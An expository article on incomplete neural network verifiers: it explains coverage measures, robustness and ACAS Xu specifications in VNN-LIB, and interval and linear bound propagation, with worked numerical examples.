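# Incomplete verifiers for neural networks: what share of safe networks they certify, and how that share is measured

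## What an incomplete verifier decides, and three meanings of coverage

A neural network verifier is a program that searches for a mathematical proof that a trained network has a required property on every input in some set. Testing cannot usually provide this proof, because the set usually holds infinitely many inputs and a test run tries only finitely many. Exact reasoning about a large network often takes too long, so fast verifiers use a simplified model of the network whose possible outputs include all the real ones and some extra ones. If all of the model's outputs are acceptable, the property holds. If some are not, they may be extra ones that the network never produces, so the verifier returns "unknown". Researchers call such a verifier incomplete because it fails to certify some networks that have the property, although what it does certify is true. Its coverage is the share of the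 true cases that it certifies.

People wanted to prove things about programs long before these networks existed. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces this wish to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved a small factorial routine correct, one instruction at a time. In the late 1970s Patrick and Radhia Cousot formalized abstract interpretation, a theory of how to analyse a program on whole sets of values at once. For instance, an analyser might keep only a range for each variable, which loses detail but never leaves out a value the program could produce.

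Little work on verifying neural networks predates 2017. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) lists 39 works on verifying robustness, of which three date from before 2017 and nineteen from 2017 and 2018. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) classes Reluplex (2017) and the later Marabou as complete verifiers, and AI2 (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) as sound but incomplete. AI2 adapted abstract interpretation to neural networks.

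### Networks, specifications and verdicts

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies an activation function to each entry of the result. The networks discussed here use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Layer i therefore computes zᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where z₀ is the network's input x. The output layer often omits the ReLU.

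Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use an example small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs, and one of the outputs is enough for present purposes:

z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
y₁ = max(0, z₁ + 3z₂)

A specification consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of permitted outputs. The network f meets the specification if x ∈ X implies f(x) ∈ Y. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), uses this form. For the small network, X is the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and Y is the set of outputs where y₁ does not exceed some limit. The most studied specification is local robustness, where X contains every input within a small distance of a given image and Y contains the outputs that leave the predicted class unchanged.

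A query is one network paired with one specification. It is safe if the network meets the specification on every input in X, the set of inputs the specification covers. The network in a safe query can still give wrong outputs on every input outside X.

A verifier can return three verdicts on a query. "Certified" means it has proved the property. "Violated" means it has found an input in X whose output breaks the condition. "Unknown" means it has done neither. Raw results from VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, use different terms. The competition calls a query together with its time limit an "instance", and its specification files describe the counterexample rather than the desired behaviour (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A verifier therefore reports "unsat" when it has proved the property,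 because no counterexample exists, and "sat" when it has found a violation.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if every query it certifies is safe. It is complete if it certifies every safe query, given enough time. From here on, "incomplete verifier" means a sound verifier that returns "unknown" on some safe queries.

Authors define "complete" differently, which can mislead readers. Liu and colleagues first use the definition above, under which a complete algorithm reports that the property holds whenever it does hold. Later in the same survey, they also require that a complete solver never return "unknown" and that any violation it reports be real. Kwiatkowska and Zhang adopt this stricter definition. A verifier that certified every safe query but returned "unknown" on every unsafe one would meet only the first definition.

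The stricter definition also allows an incomplete solver to answer "violated" when its enlarged set of outputs extends outside Y, even if all the real outputs stay inside. A user therefore has good reason to ask for an input whose real output falls outside Y before believing such an answer.

Meng and colleagues use "complete" for a verifier that raises no false alarms but may miss violations. A program that answered "safe" to everything would be complete in this sense, so completeness alone gives no protection. In most other writing, "complete verifier" means one that is also sound, and the phrase has that meaning below. Albarghouthi records another pair of labels, "complete" for methods that solve a system of constraints and "approximate" for methods based on abstraction.

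Papers even use opposite names for the same error. When a verifier rejects a safe network, Meng and colleagues call it a false positive, because they treat the alarm as the positive result. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) calls it a false negative, because it treats the certificate as the positive result. It is safer to avoid both terms and speak of a safe query that the verifier did not certify.

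### What "unknown" leaves open

The simplest fast method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron separately. On the square, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so z₁ and z₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y₁ lies between 0 and 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. The true maximum of y₁ is 6, at the corner where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The upper bound is too high because the method bounds z₁ and z₂ separately, although they depend on the same inputs and cannot both equal 2. Both inputs must be 1 for z₁ to reach 2, while z₂ reaches 2 only at the corner where y₁ is largest.

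Suppose the specification says that y₁ must not exceed 9. The bound of 8 proves it. If the limit is 7, the bound proves nothing and the verifier returns "unknown", although the query is safe. If the limit is 5, the verifier again returns "unknown", but the query is unsafe because the output at the corner is 6. The verifier computes the same bound in both cases, so its verdict cannot distinguish the safe query from the unsafe one. *Cascading Robustness Verification* makes the same point about networks in general: verification may fail because the network is not robust or because the relaxation (the enlarged, simpler set of values that the verifier works with) is too loose.

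An attack, meaning a search for an input that violates the specification, can settle some of these cases. In this example, trying the corners of the square would be enough to show that the limit of 5 is violated. If an attack finds nothing, the query stays open. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) identifies inferring that a model is robust from a failed attack as invalid, because the attack tried only some inputs and the claim covers all of them.

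When a single pass of bounds can't settle a query, a complete verifier continues the analysis, commonly by splitting the query into smaller cases. Cutting the square into four quarters and computing intervals on each gives upper bounds on y₁ of 5, 1, 3 and 7. None exceeds the limit of 7, so the query is certified. Large networks can need vastly more than four pieces. Exact verification is NP-hard, and Meng and colleagues observe that designers usually give up either soundness, completeness, or an answer in reasonable time.

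In practice every run has a time limit, and a complete verifier that reaches it has neither a proof nor a counterexample, so the result is "unknown". VNN-COMP gives zero points for a timeout, a runtime error or an "unknown". Timeouts occur even on networks trained specifically to be certifiable. Ladner and colleagues report a trial of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, on six such image classifiers. With 1,000 seconds for each query, 2,994 of 60,000 queries (about 5%) timed out, and on one of the networks the rate was 14%. The competition's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, is a set of small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. Its queries originally took between seconds and days each, and a few runs never finished, whereas the 2026 limit was 116 seconds.

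The reason for an "unknown" still matters when deciding what to do next. Repeating a single pass of interval bounds will give the same answer, so only a tighter method can help. A complete verifier that timed out may reach an answer with more time or a faster machine. Its coverage figure therefore depends on the time limit and hardware as well as the verifier itself.

### Three coverages

People use "coverage" for at least three ratios. They have different denominators, and each presupposes something that its user must state.

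Network coverage holds the specification fixed and varies the network. Let P be a probability distribution over networks, and let f be a network drawn from it. Then

network coverage = Pr(f is safe and the verifier certifies f) ÷ Pr(f is safe).

The numerator is the probability of drawing a safe network that the verifier certifies, and the denominator is the probability of drawing a safe network at all. The ratio is undefined without P. P can be a finite list of networks with equal weights. For example, each of the first four ACAS Xu properties applies to all 45 networks, so one could measure the share of safe networks that a verifier certifies for a given property. P can also be the distribution of networks that a particular training procedure produces from random starting weights. The choice of P matters because, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* points out, a relaxation tends to be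 loose on networks whose training did not use it, so the same verifier can do well on one population and badly on another.

Query coverage replaces the distribution by a finite set Q of queries, in which networks and specifications may both vary:

query coverage = (number of safe queries in Q that the verifier certifies) ÷ (number of safe queries in Q).

The full ACAS Xu benchmark is such a set, with 186 queries that cover four properties on each of 45 networks and six more properties on one network each. Query coverage depends on who assembled Q and how. For one of the competition's image benchmarks, the organizers report that the proposers removed every query that plain CROWN, a fast incomplete verifier, could prove. Plain CROWN therefore has zero query coverage on the remaining queries, which is no evidence about how it performs elsewhere.

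Query coverage differs from the figure that is easiest to read from a results file. For example, suppose a sound verifier, paired with an attack, runs on 100 queries, 70 of which are safe.

| | Certified | Unknown | Violated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 56 | 14 | 0 | 70 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| All queries | 56 | 20 | 24 | 100 |

Query coverage is 56 ÷ 70, or 80%. The certified share of all queries is 56 ÷ 100, or 56%, and it depends on the quality of both the verifier and the networks. If only 50 of the queries had been safe and the verifier had certified 40 of them, coverage would still be 80%, but the certified share would drop to 40%. Certified accuracy, which papers on robust image classifiers usually report, also divides by all test inputs, so it doesn't measure coverage either.

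The person who runs the verifier sees only the bottom row of the table. The 20 "unknown" queries might all be safe or all be unsafe, so the number of safe queries is between 56 and 76, and coverage is between 74% and 100%. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the true answer to a competition query is generally not known in advance.

One solution is to construct queries whose answer is known. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built 225 queries designed to be safe. Although α,β-CROWN is a complete verifier, it certified only 193 of them within 600 seconds per query, a query coverage of 86%. Excluding the 22 queries whose "safe" label rests on a numerical search rather than a proof, it certified 177 of 203, or 87%.

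Coverage means little unless the verifier is sound. A program that certifies every query has full coverage, but it is unsound if any query is unsafe. On the invented set, it would certify all 30 unsafe queries. Both formulas therefore count only safe queries in the numerator. Without that restriction, this program would score 100 ÷ 70, or 143%. The restriction doesn't change the score of a sound verifier, which never certifies an unsafe query. A sound verifier can still have zero coverage, as a program that returns "unknown" on every query does.

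Certified region share concerns a single network and a single specification, and it varies the input:

certified region share = (volume of the part of X on which the verifier has proved the condition) ÷ (volume of X).

The denominator of the certified region share is the whole region, including any part where the network breaks the condition. In the earlier example of the small network with a limit of 5, the bounds on the four quarters were 5, 1, 3 and 7, so the verifier has proved the condition on three quarters of the square and the certified region share is 75%. The inputs that break the limit fill a small patch near one corner, 5/288 of the area, so the condition holds on about 98.3% of the square, which is the most that even a perfect verifier could certify. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the term "quantitative verification" for computing the proportion of inputs that satisfy a condition,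 and the certified region share is a lower bound on that proportion.

This ratio depends on the choice of a measure on the inputs. Volume counts every point of X equally, but the inputs that a network receives in use are rarely spread evenly over X. If most of them fell near the corner where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, a network with a share of 75% by volume could still break its limit most of the time. One can replace volume with a probability distribution over inputs if the distribution is known.

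## Stating the property to be certified

All three ratios require a specification, which is hard to write because people mostly use neural networks for tasks they cannot define exactly. For example, nobody has a formula that picks out the arrays of pixels that show a 7. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks that if we could state correctness in precise mathematical terms, we would probably not need a network. A specification therefore captures only part of what its author wants, and a certificate covers only that part.

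Local robustness became the standard choice because it requires only one labelled image and a distance, not a full definition of correct behaviour. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a tool for specifying and verifying machine-learning models, explains that full functional specifications for images or text are often impractical to write, but local robustness still applies.

### One robustness property in full

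Take an image a of a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. It has 784 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network has ten outputs, y₀ to y₉, one score for each digit, and it predicts the digit with the highest score. For a radius ε, the property is:

for every x with |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 at each pixel i,
y₇(x) > yⱼ(x) for every digit j other than 7.

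The first line is the input set, a box around the image in which each pixel may change by at most ε. The second is the output condition. To certify the query, a verifier must show that all nine differences y₇ − yⱼ are positive everywhere in the box.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that in practice verifiers search for a counterexample. Here, a counterexample is an x in the box for which yⱼ(x) ≥ y₇(x) for some digit j other than 7. A tie counts as a violation because the property requires 7 to have a strictly higher score.

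Two mistakes are easy to make when defining the input set. The first is omitting the condition 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1. The box then contains inputs that are not images, and the verifier may report a violation at an input with a negative pixel value. The second is failing to rescale the radius, since many systems rescale pixels before the network receives them. If a system divides by 0.25, a radius of 8/255 (about 0.031) in pixel values becomes about 0.125 at the network's input. A user who enters 0.031 there certifies a box only a quarter as wide as intended.

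### The VNN-LIB format

Most verifiers read such a question in the VNN-LIB format, which VNN-COMP has used since its second edition. A query consists of two files, one with the network in ONNX, a general exchange format for neural networks, and one with the constraints. The example below describes a two-pixel image with values 0.5 and 0.2, a radius of 0.1, and three classes, of which class 0 is correct. It uses version 2.0 syntax and omits the opening line that gives the version number.

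```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [3]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.4) (<= X[0] 0.6)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.1) (<= X[1] 0.3)))
(assert (or (>= Y[1] Y[0]) (>= Y[2] Y[0])))
```

The last line describes a counterexample, in which class 1 or class 2 scores at least as high as class 0. Whoever writes the file therefore has to negate the property by hand, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) counts among the format's weaknesses. A mistake here is hard to notice. With "and" in place of "or", the verifier would look for an input on which both other classes match or beat class 0, and "unsat" would prove only that class 0 always outscores at least one other class. Real files are also long. The paper mentions a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics and a couple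 of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. It describes two languages, Vehicle and CAISAR's, in which the user writes the property once and links it to a dataset, and software produces the individual queries.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumed a single network with one input and one output. Benchmark designers worked around the format's limits by changing the network. One team wanted to compare a controller's output with a formula in its input, so they added connections that copy the input to the output layer. Another team, working on power grids, built the grid's trigonometric equations into the network because VNN-LIB had no sine or cosine. Users who needed several networks merged them into one file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the merged file is not the one that runs in deployment, and that a solver cannot reuse results from one copy of a network when it analyses the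 next.

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025, and the 2026 competition was the first to support it. A query can now declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can constrain values inside a network. If two declarations refer to the same network, the user marks them "equal-to". Users can then state monotonicity: the counterexample is a pair of inputs where the first is smaller but gets the larger output. If two networks share a structure but have different weights, as before and after compression, the user marks them "isomorphic-to". Four benchmarks of 50 queries each in the 2026 competition, including one on monotonicity in ACAS Xu networks, exist only in the new version. Version 2.0 also has a formal grammar and gives each query an exact mathematical meaning, given the meaning of the network file.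 Users still have to write the counterexample, and the grammar has sums, differences and products but no trigonometric functions.

Even a numerical tolerance changes the property. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints slightly, to allow for rounding. Ladner and colleagues point out that one verifier could then prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the loosened version, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organizers stopped allowing any tolerance on the input.

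### Test images, operating rules and whole state spaces

Robustness properties take their input sets from data, usually as regions around test images, but the rules for the aircraft advisory system ACAS Xu come from the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software. The networks receive five measurements (distance, angles and speeds) and score five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Cordeiro and colleagues paraphrase property 3 as requiring that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. The input set is a box of such encounters, which can be defined without any recorded examples.

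The output conditions also differ. A robustness proof must show that nine inequalities all hold on the whole box. Property 3 requires only that at least one of the other four advisories score lower than "clear of conflict" at each input, and which one does so can vary between inputs. A verifier that bounds each score difference separately over the whole region may therefore fail however tight its bounds are, and succeed only after splitting the region.

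The cersyve benchmark asks for more, because its properties must hold at every state of a controlled system within fixed limits. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, train a network V that marks states from which a given controller will never break a safety constraint. The constraint has the form h(x) ≤ 0, for example that a robot keeps its distance from obstacles, and V marks a state x as safe when V(x) ≤ 0. If x′ is the state one time step later, V must satisfy two conditions:

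V(x) ≤ 0 implies h(x) ≤ 0
V(x) ≤ 0 implies V(x′) ≤ 0

The first condition means that a marked state respects the constraint now, and the second means that the next state is also marked, so every later state respects the constraint too. A single exception would invalidate this argument, so the input set has to be the whole state space. Yang and colleagues combine V, the controller and the equations of motion into a single network with two outputs, so that an ordinary verifier can search for a state where the first output is at most zero and the second is positive. The proof is then about those equations. Another control benchmark in the competition uses a small network trained to approximate the motion of a quadrotor drone, so a certificate there applies to the approximation, and to a real drone only as far as the two agree.

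| | Robustness | ACAS Xu | cersyve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input set | A small box around one image | A range of encounters | Every state within fixed limits |
| Where it comes from | Test data | Engineers' rules | Limits on the system's state |
| What one query settles | One image | One rule on one network | One network V |

A coverage figure of 80% means something different in each column. For robustness, the verifier confirmed four out of five of the images around which the network is robust, and each of those proofs is useful by itself. For ACAS Xu, it confirmed four out of five of the pairs of rule and network in which the rule holds. The system relies on 45 networks, so even one unproved pair leaves the argument for the whole system incomplete. For cersyve, a partial proof is of little use, since the argument needs both conditions at every marked state. There the figure is an estimate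 of how often a designer with a valid V can get it confirmed, provided that the new V resembles those in the benchmark.

### Larger radii and vacuous properties

A certificate for a region holds for every subset of it, so a proof at ε = 0.05 also covers ε = 0.03 for the same image and network. A counterexample found at ε = 0.03 also lies in the larger box, so it disproves the property at ε = 0.05 too. If a verifier proves the property on only some pieces of a region, the guarantee still holds on those pieces, and they count towards the certified region share.

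Enlarging ε makes some safe queries unsafe, because the larger box reaches an input that the network classifies differently. It also makes the queries that stay safe harder to prove, because bounds usually loosen as the box grows. Both effects appear in the results of *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, for which Afzal, Gupta and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks at two radii. The last column of the table gives the lowest query coverage compatible with their counts, assuming every query that timed out was safe.

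| Network | ε | Certified | Violated | Timed out | Coverage at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.03 | 294 | 695 | 4 | 99% |
| 2 layers | 0.05 | 96 | 881 | 16 | 86% |
| 4 layers | 0.03 | 518 | 340 | 68 | 88% |
| 4 layers | 0.05 | 160 | 584 | 182 | 47% |
| 6 layers | 0.03 | 402 | 313 | 125 | 76% |
| 6 layers | 0.05 | 102 | 507 | 231 | 31% |

For the four-layer network, the number of certificates fell by more than two thirds, mainly because many more queries were unsafe. Timeouts also rose, which makes the coverage much less certain. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without its radius.

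A network can also meet a specification without being useful. A classifier that answers "7" to every image is robust around every image at every radius. If the weights of its last layer are all zero, even interval bounds are enough to prove this. Many specifications, including the one that Afzal and colleagues start from, only require the network to keep its own prediction, so the constant classifier is safe on every query. If the specification instead requires the correct label, the classifier is safe only on images of 7s, about a tenth of MNIST. Query coverage is 100% in both cases because its denominator contains only the safe queries, so coverage doesn't reveal the problem, though accuracy does.

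Operating rules and the conditions on safety certificates can both hold trivially. A controller that always advises a strong left turn satisfies property 3, since it never advises "clear of conflict"; a second rule that requires "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away would exclude it. In the cersyve setting, if V is positive everywhere, no state is marked safe, so both conditions hold trivially and the certificate is useless. Yang and colleagues found that training on counterexamples tends to shrink the region marked safe, sometimes until it disappears, and they added a term to the training objective to counteract this.

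Requiring robustness around every possible image would avoid dependence on test images, but only constant classifiers meet that requirement. Any image can be turned into any other through a chain of steps no larger than ε, and if no step may change the class, all images have the same class. A useful global property must therefore allow decision boundaries. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses a second parameter δ and requires that inputs within ε of each other have outputs within δ of each other. Cordeiro and colleagues mention another version, which permits a change of class only close to a decision boundary. Both properties compare two runs of the network, so a specification for a single run cannot express them.

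### Where specification and intent part ways

Local robustness assumes that the right answer is the same everywhere in the box. When it isn't, the verifier reports a violation if the network changes its answer in a way a person would accept as correct. If the network keeps the same answer, the verifier certifies it even though that answer is wrong for part of the box.

Afzal and colleagues studied the acceptable violations. In one example, α,β-CROWN altered an image of a 0 until the network classified it as a 6, and the altered image does look like a 6. To count such cases, they used a panel of other classifiers, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They counted a violation as acceptable if about 30% of the panel gave the altered image the same label as the network did. Across all their runs, 190 of 3,320 violations on MNIST (5.7%) and 75 of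 2,231 on CIFAR-10 (3.4%) were acceptable.

The panel was sometimes wrong. After checking its decisions by hand for the two-layer MNIST network at ε = 0.03, the team counted 79 acceptable violations out of 695, or 11% (the paper prints 12.86%, which does not match its own counts). Many of these images are ambiguous, so the researchers tried a looser specification that lets the network choose any label the panel considers plausible for the original image. The share of acceptable violations on that network dropped to 3%. Over all six MNIST runs, the number of certified queries rose from 1,572 to 1,682 with the same networks and verification algorithm. However, if the panel wrongly lists a label as plausible, a network may choose that label and still be certified.

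The opposite failure is more serious because it does not show in the results. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined an MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. They altered test images within that distance, trying to turn each into a different digit. According to human labellers, an automated method succeeded on 37% of the images and manual editing on 88%. The certified model agreed with the labellers on only 60% of the automated images and 12% of the manual ones. The proofs were valid, but the specification was wrong because it required the model to keep the original label even when the digit had changed.

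A smaller radius reduces the problem. The two methods changed the human label on 21% and 26% of images at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.5 the specification is contradictory, because a grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is within that distance of every image and would have to be labelled both 7 and 3. Radii for colour photographs are far smaller, between 1/255 and 8/255 in the competition's certified-training benchmark. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same trade-off for these images once researchers can train models that are robust at larger radii.

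It is hard to avoid this problem by choosing a better measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as classifying the images. With such a distance, one could classify any new image perfectly by copying the label of the nearest labelled image.

### Inputs that no certificate covers

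A robustness certificate for a test image covers only the box of images in which every pixel is within ε of its value in the test image. If a handwritten digit moves sideways by one pixel, some pixels at the edge of the stroke usually switch from nearly white to nearly black, which puts the shifted copy outside even a box of radius 0.4.

What users would like to cover is the set of inputs that the network will meet in operation. Cordeiro and colleagues note that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition, so specifications approximate it with small regions around known examples. Some benchmarks try to derive more realistic regions:

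- In one on distribution shift, a second network generates slanted versions of a digit, and the input set is a ball of settings for that generator.
- MetaRoom covers the images that a camera would record as it moves, though only over distances like a hundredth of a millimetre.
- For safeNLP, software rewrites a sentence in many ways that should preserve its meaning and converts each version to a list of 30 numbers. The input set is the smallest box that contains them all.

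Each of these replaces an assumption about pixels with an assumption about a generator, a camera model or a rewriting program. The safeNLP box can miss paraphrases that the software did not produce, and it contains points that correspond to no sentence. Cordeiro and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a yes-or-no input coded as 1 or 0. Verifiers handle the interval from 0 to 1 more easily than two separate values, so authors often specify the interval. A counterexample at 0.97 then matches neither answer, but the query still counts as unsafe and is excluded from the denominator of query coverage.

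Another approach gives up guarantees for single inputs and bounds the average loss when the distribution of inputs changes. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* proves that

average loss in use ≤ average loss on the training distribution + ρ × L.

Here ρ limits how far, on average, one would have to move the training inputs to turn them into the inputs met in use. L limits how fast the loss can change as the input moves, and a sound verifier can help to compute it. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, the training loss is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. With L = 2, the loss in use is at most 0.25. With L = 20, the bound is 2.05, which is useless because the loss can never exceed 1. The theorem also assumes that the shift doesn't change the right answer for any given input, or the probability of each answer where there is more than one. The loss must change gradually with the network's output,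 which rules out a count of errors. To set ρ, one must either choose how much shift to guard against or collect data from the place of use.

### What to state beside a certificate

A reader can interpret a certificate only if its author supplies the following.

- The exact network file, with the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions. Roy and colleagues note that people sometimes leave these out, although the meaning of a query depends on both. A certificate does not carry over to a retrained or compressed network.
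- The input set in the units that the network receives, including any rescaling and clipping, and for robustness the radius and the type of distance.
- The output condition, including how it treats ties, any tolerance, and whether it refers to the correct label or to the network's own prediction.
- The origin of the queries, and any that the author removed beforehand.
- Evidence that the property is not vacuous: accuracy for a classifier, the size of the marked region for a safety certificate.
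- For a controller, the equations of motion that the proof assumes.
- Evidence that the right answer really is constant across the input set, such as human labels for images at the edge of the box.
- The share of inputs in actual use that fall inside the certified regions. For a system like ACAS Xu, one can compute it by comparing recorded encounters with the boxes in the rules. For robustness around test images it will often be close to zero.

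## Computing a certificate: intervals, linear bounds and splitting

Fast verifiers certify a property by computing an upper bound on the network's output over the whole input set. Interval bounds take the least computation. Linear bounds and linear programs take more because they track how neurons depend on the input. Branch and bound applies any of these methods to smaller and smaller pieces of the query.

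### One output to bound

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reduces every property to the sign of a single number by adding layers to the network. For the image of a 7, an extra linear layer computes the nine differences yⱼ − y₇ and a further layer takes the largest. The property holds if that largest difference is negative on the whole box. For conditions joined by "or", such as property 3 of ACAS Xu, the last layer takes the smallest value instead. One procedure can then handle every query, although the added layers don't make any query easier.

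*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) also recommends merging the property with the network's last linear layer. Suppose a hidden neuron h lies between 0 and 2, and the last layer computes y₇ = h + 1 and y₃ = h. Separate intervals put y₇ between 1 and 3 and y₃ between 0 and 2, which would allow y₃ − y₇ to be as large as 1. If the verifier subtracts the two formulas first, h cancels and the difference is −1.

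A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to compare the methods. Write s for the weighted sum that enters a neuron and h for the neuron's output:

s₁ = x, s₂ = 2x
h₁ = max(0, s₁), h₂ = max(0, s₂)
f(x) = 2h₁ − h₂

The input x lies between −1 and 1, and the property is f(x) ≤ 0.5. Since max(0, 2x) equals 2·max(0, x), the two terms cancel and f is zero everywhere, so the query is safe with a margin of 0.5.

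### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from the box of inputs and computes a box for each layer in turn. Gowal and colleagues describe each box by its centre μ and its radius r, which has one entry per neuron. A layer with weights W and biases b changes them as follows, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed:

new centre = Wμ + b
new radius = |W|r

The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier simply applies it to both ends of each interval.

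In the example, s₁ lies in [−1, 1] and s₂ in [−2, 2]. After the ReLUs, h₁ lies in [0, 1] and h₂ in [0, 2]. The centres of these intervals are 0.5 and 1, and so are their radii. The output weights 2 and −1 give a centre of 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0 and a radius of 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2, so f lies in [−2, 2]. The upper bound of 2 exceeds 0.5, so the verifier returns "unknown".

The method is sound because each box contains every value that its layer can produce from the previous box. The first box is the input set, so the last one contains every output the network can produce from that set. The method needs two matrix multiplications per layer, about as much computation as running the network on two inputs.

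As in the earlier two-input network, the bound is loose because interval arithmetic does not account for the neurons' dependence on the same input. It gets 2 by combining h₁ = 1, which occurs only at x = 1, with h₂ = 0, which occurs only when x ≤ 0.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps that dependence by bounding each neuron with linear functions of earlier ones. The weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need linear bounds. Suppose the verifier has computed that s lies between l and u.

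- If l ≥ 0, the ReLU changes nothing and h = s.
- If u ≤ 0, the output is always zero and h = 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is "unstable", and two lines enclose it: αs ≤ h ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l), where α is any number from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at s = l and s = u. The graph bends upwards, so it never rises above this line. The lower line is valid because αs is at most s when s is positive and at most 0 when s is negative.

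The verifier then works backwards from the output. To bound the output from above, it replaces each h with a positive coefficient by its upper line and each h with a negative coefficient by its lower line. The result is a linear function of the weighted sums in the last hidden layer, which are linear functions of the neurons one layer earlier. The verifier repeats the replacement until only the inputs remain. Each step can only raise the bound, so the final linear function lies above the network's output everywhere in the input set. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, prove this for networks of any depth and call the method CROWN.

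Finding the maximum of a linear function over a box takes one line of arithmetic. If the function is c·x + d and each input may move by ε from its value in x₀, the maximum is

c·x₀ + d + ε(|c₁| + |c₂| + …),

because the worst case moves each input in the direction that raises the function. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the version for other distances. If a p-norm limits the perturbation, the sum of absolute values becomes the q-norm of c, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

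In the running example both neurons are unstable. The output needs an upper line for h₁, which is (x + 1)/2, and a lower line for h₂, which is 2αx. Substituting them gives

f(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)/2 − 2αx = 1 + (1 − 2α)x,

and the maximum over [−1, 1] is 1 + |1 − 2α|. The bound is 2 if α is 0 or 1, and falls to 1 if α is ½.

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which chooses α by almost the same rule as CROWN. Both methods take whichever of 0 and 1 leaves the smaller area between the lines and the ReLU. They differ only when u = −l, where CROWN takes 1 and DeepPoly takes 0. This is the case for both neurons in the example. CROWN obtains f(x) ≤ 1 − x and DeepPoly obtains f(x) ≤ 1 + x, and each has a maximum of 2, no better than intervals. When u = −l, every α from 0 to 1 leaves the same area, so minimising the area does not single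 out α = ½, which would halve the bound.

An older method, Fast-Lin, always makes the two lines parallel, which here means α = ½, and it does better than both. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on real networks. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN certified an average radius of 0.00169, 26% larger than Fast-Lin's 0.00134. No fixed rule is best for every network. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual remedy, α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to tighten the final bound. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any point.

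Linear bounds can be tighter than intervals without any such search. In the earlier two-input network, intervals gave y₁ ≤ 8, which was too loose to prove the limit of 7. The linear upper bounds are z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and z₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, so z₁ + 3z₂ ≤ 2x₁ − x₂ + 4, which is at most 7 on the square. Kwiatkowska and Zhang also obtain 7, which certifies the query in a single pass.

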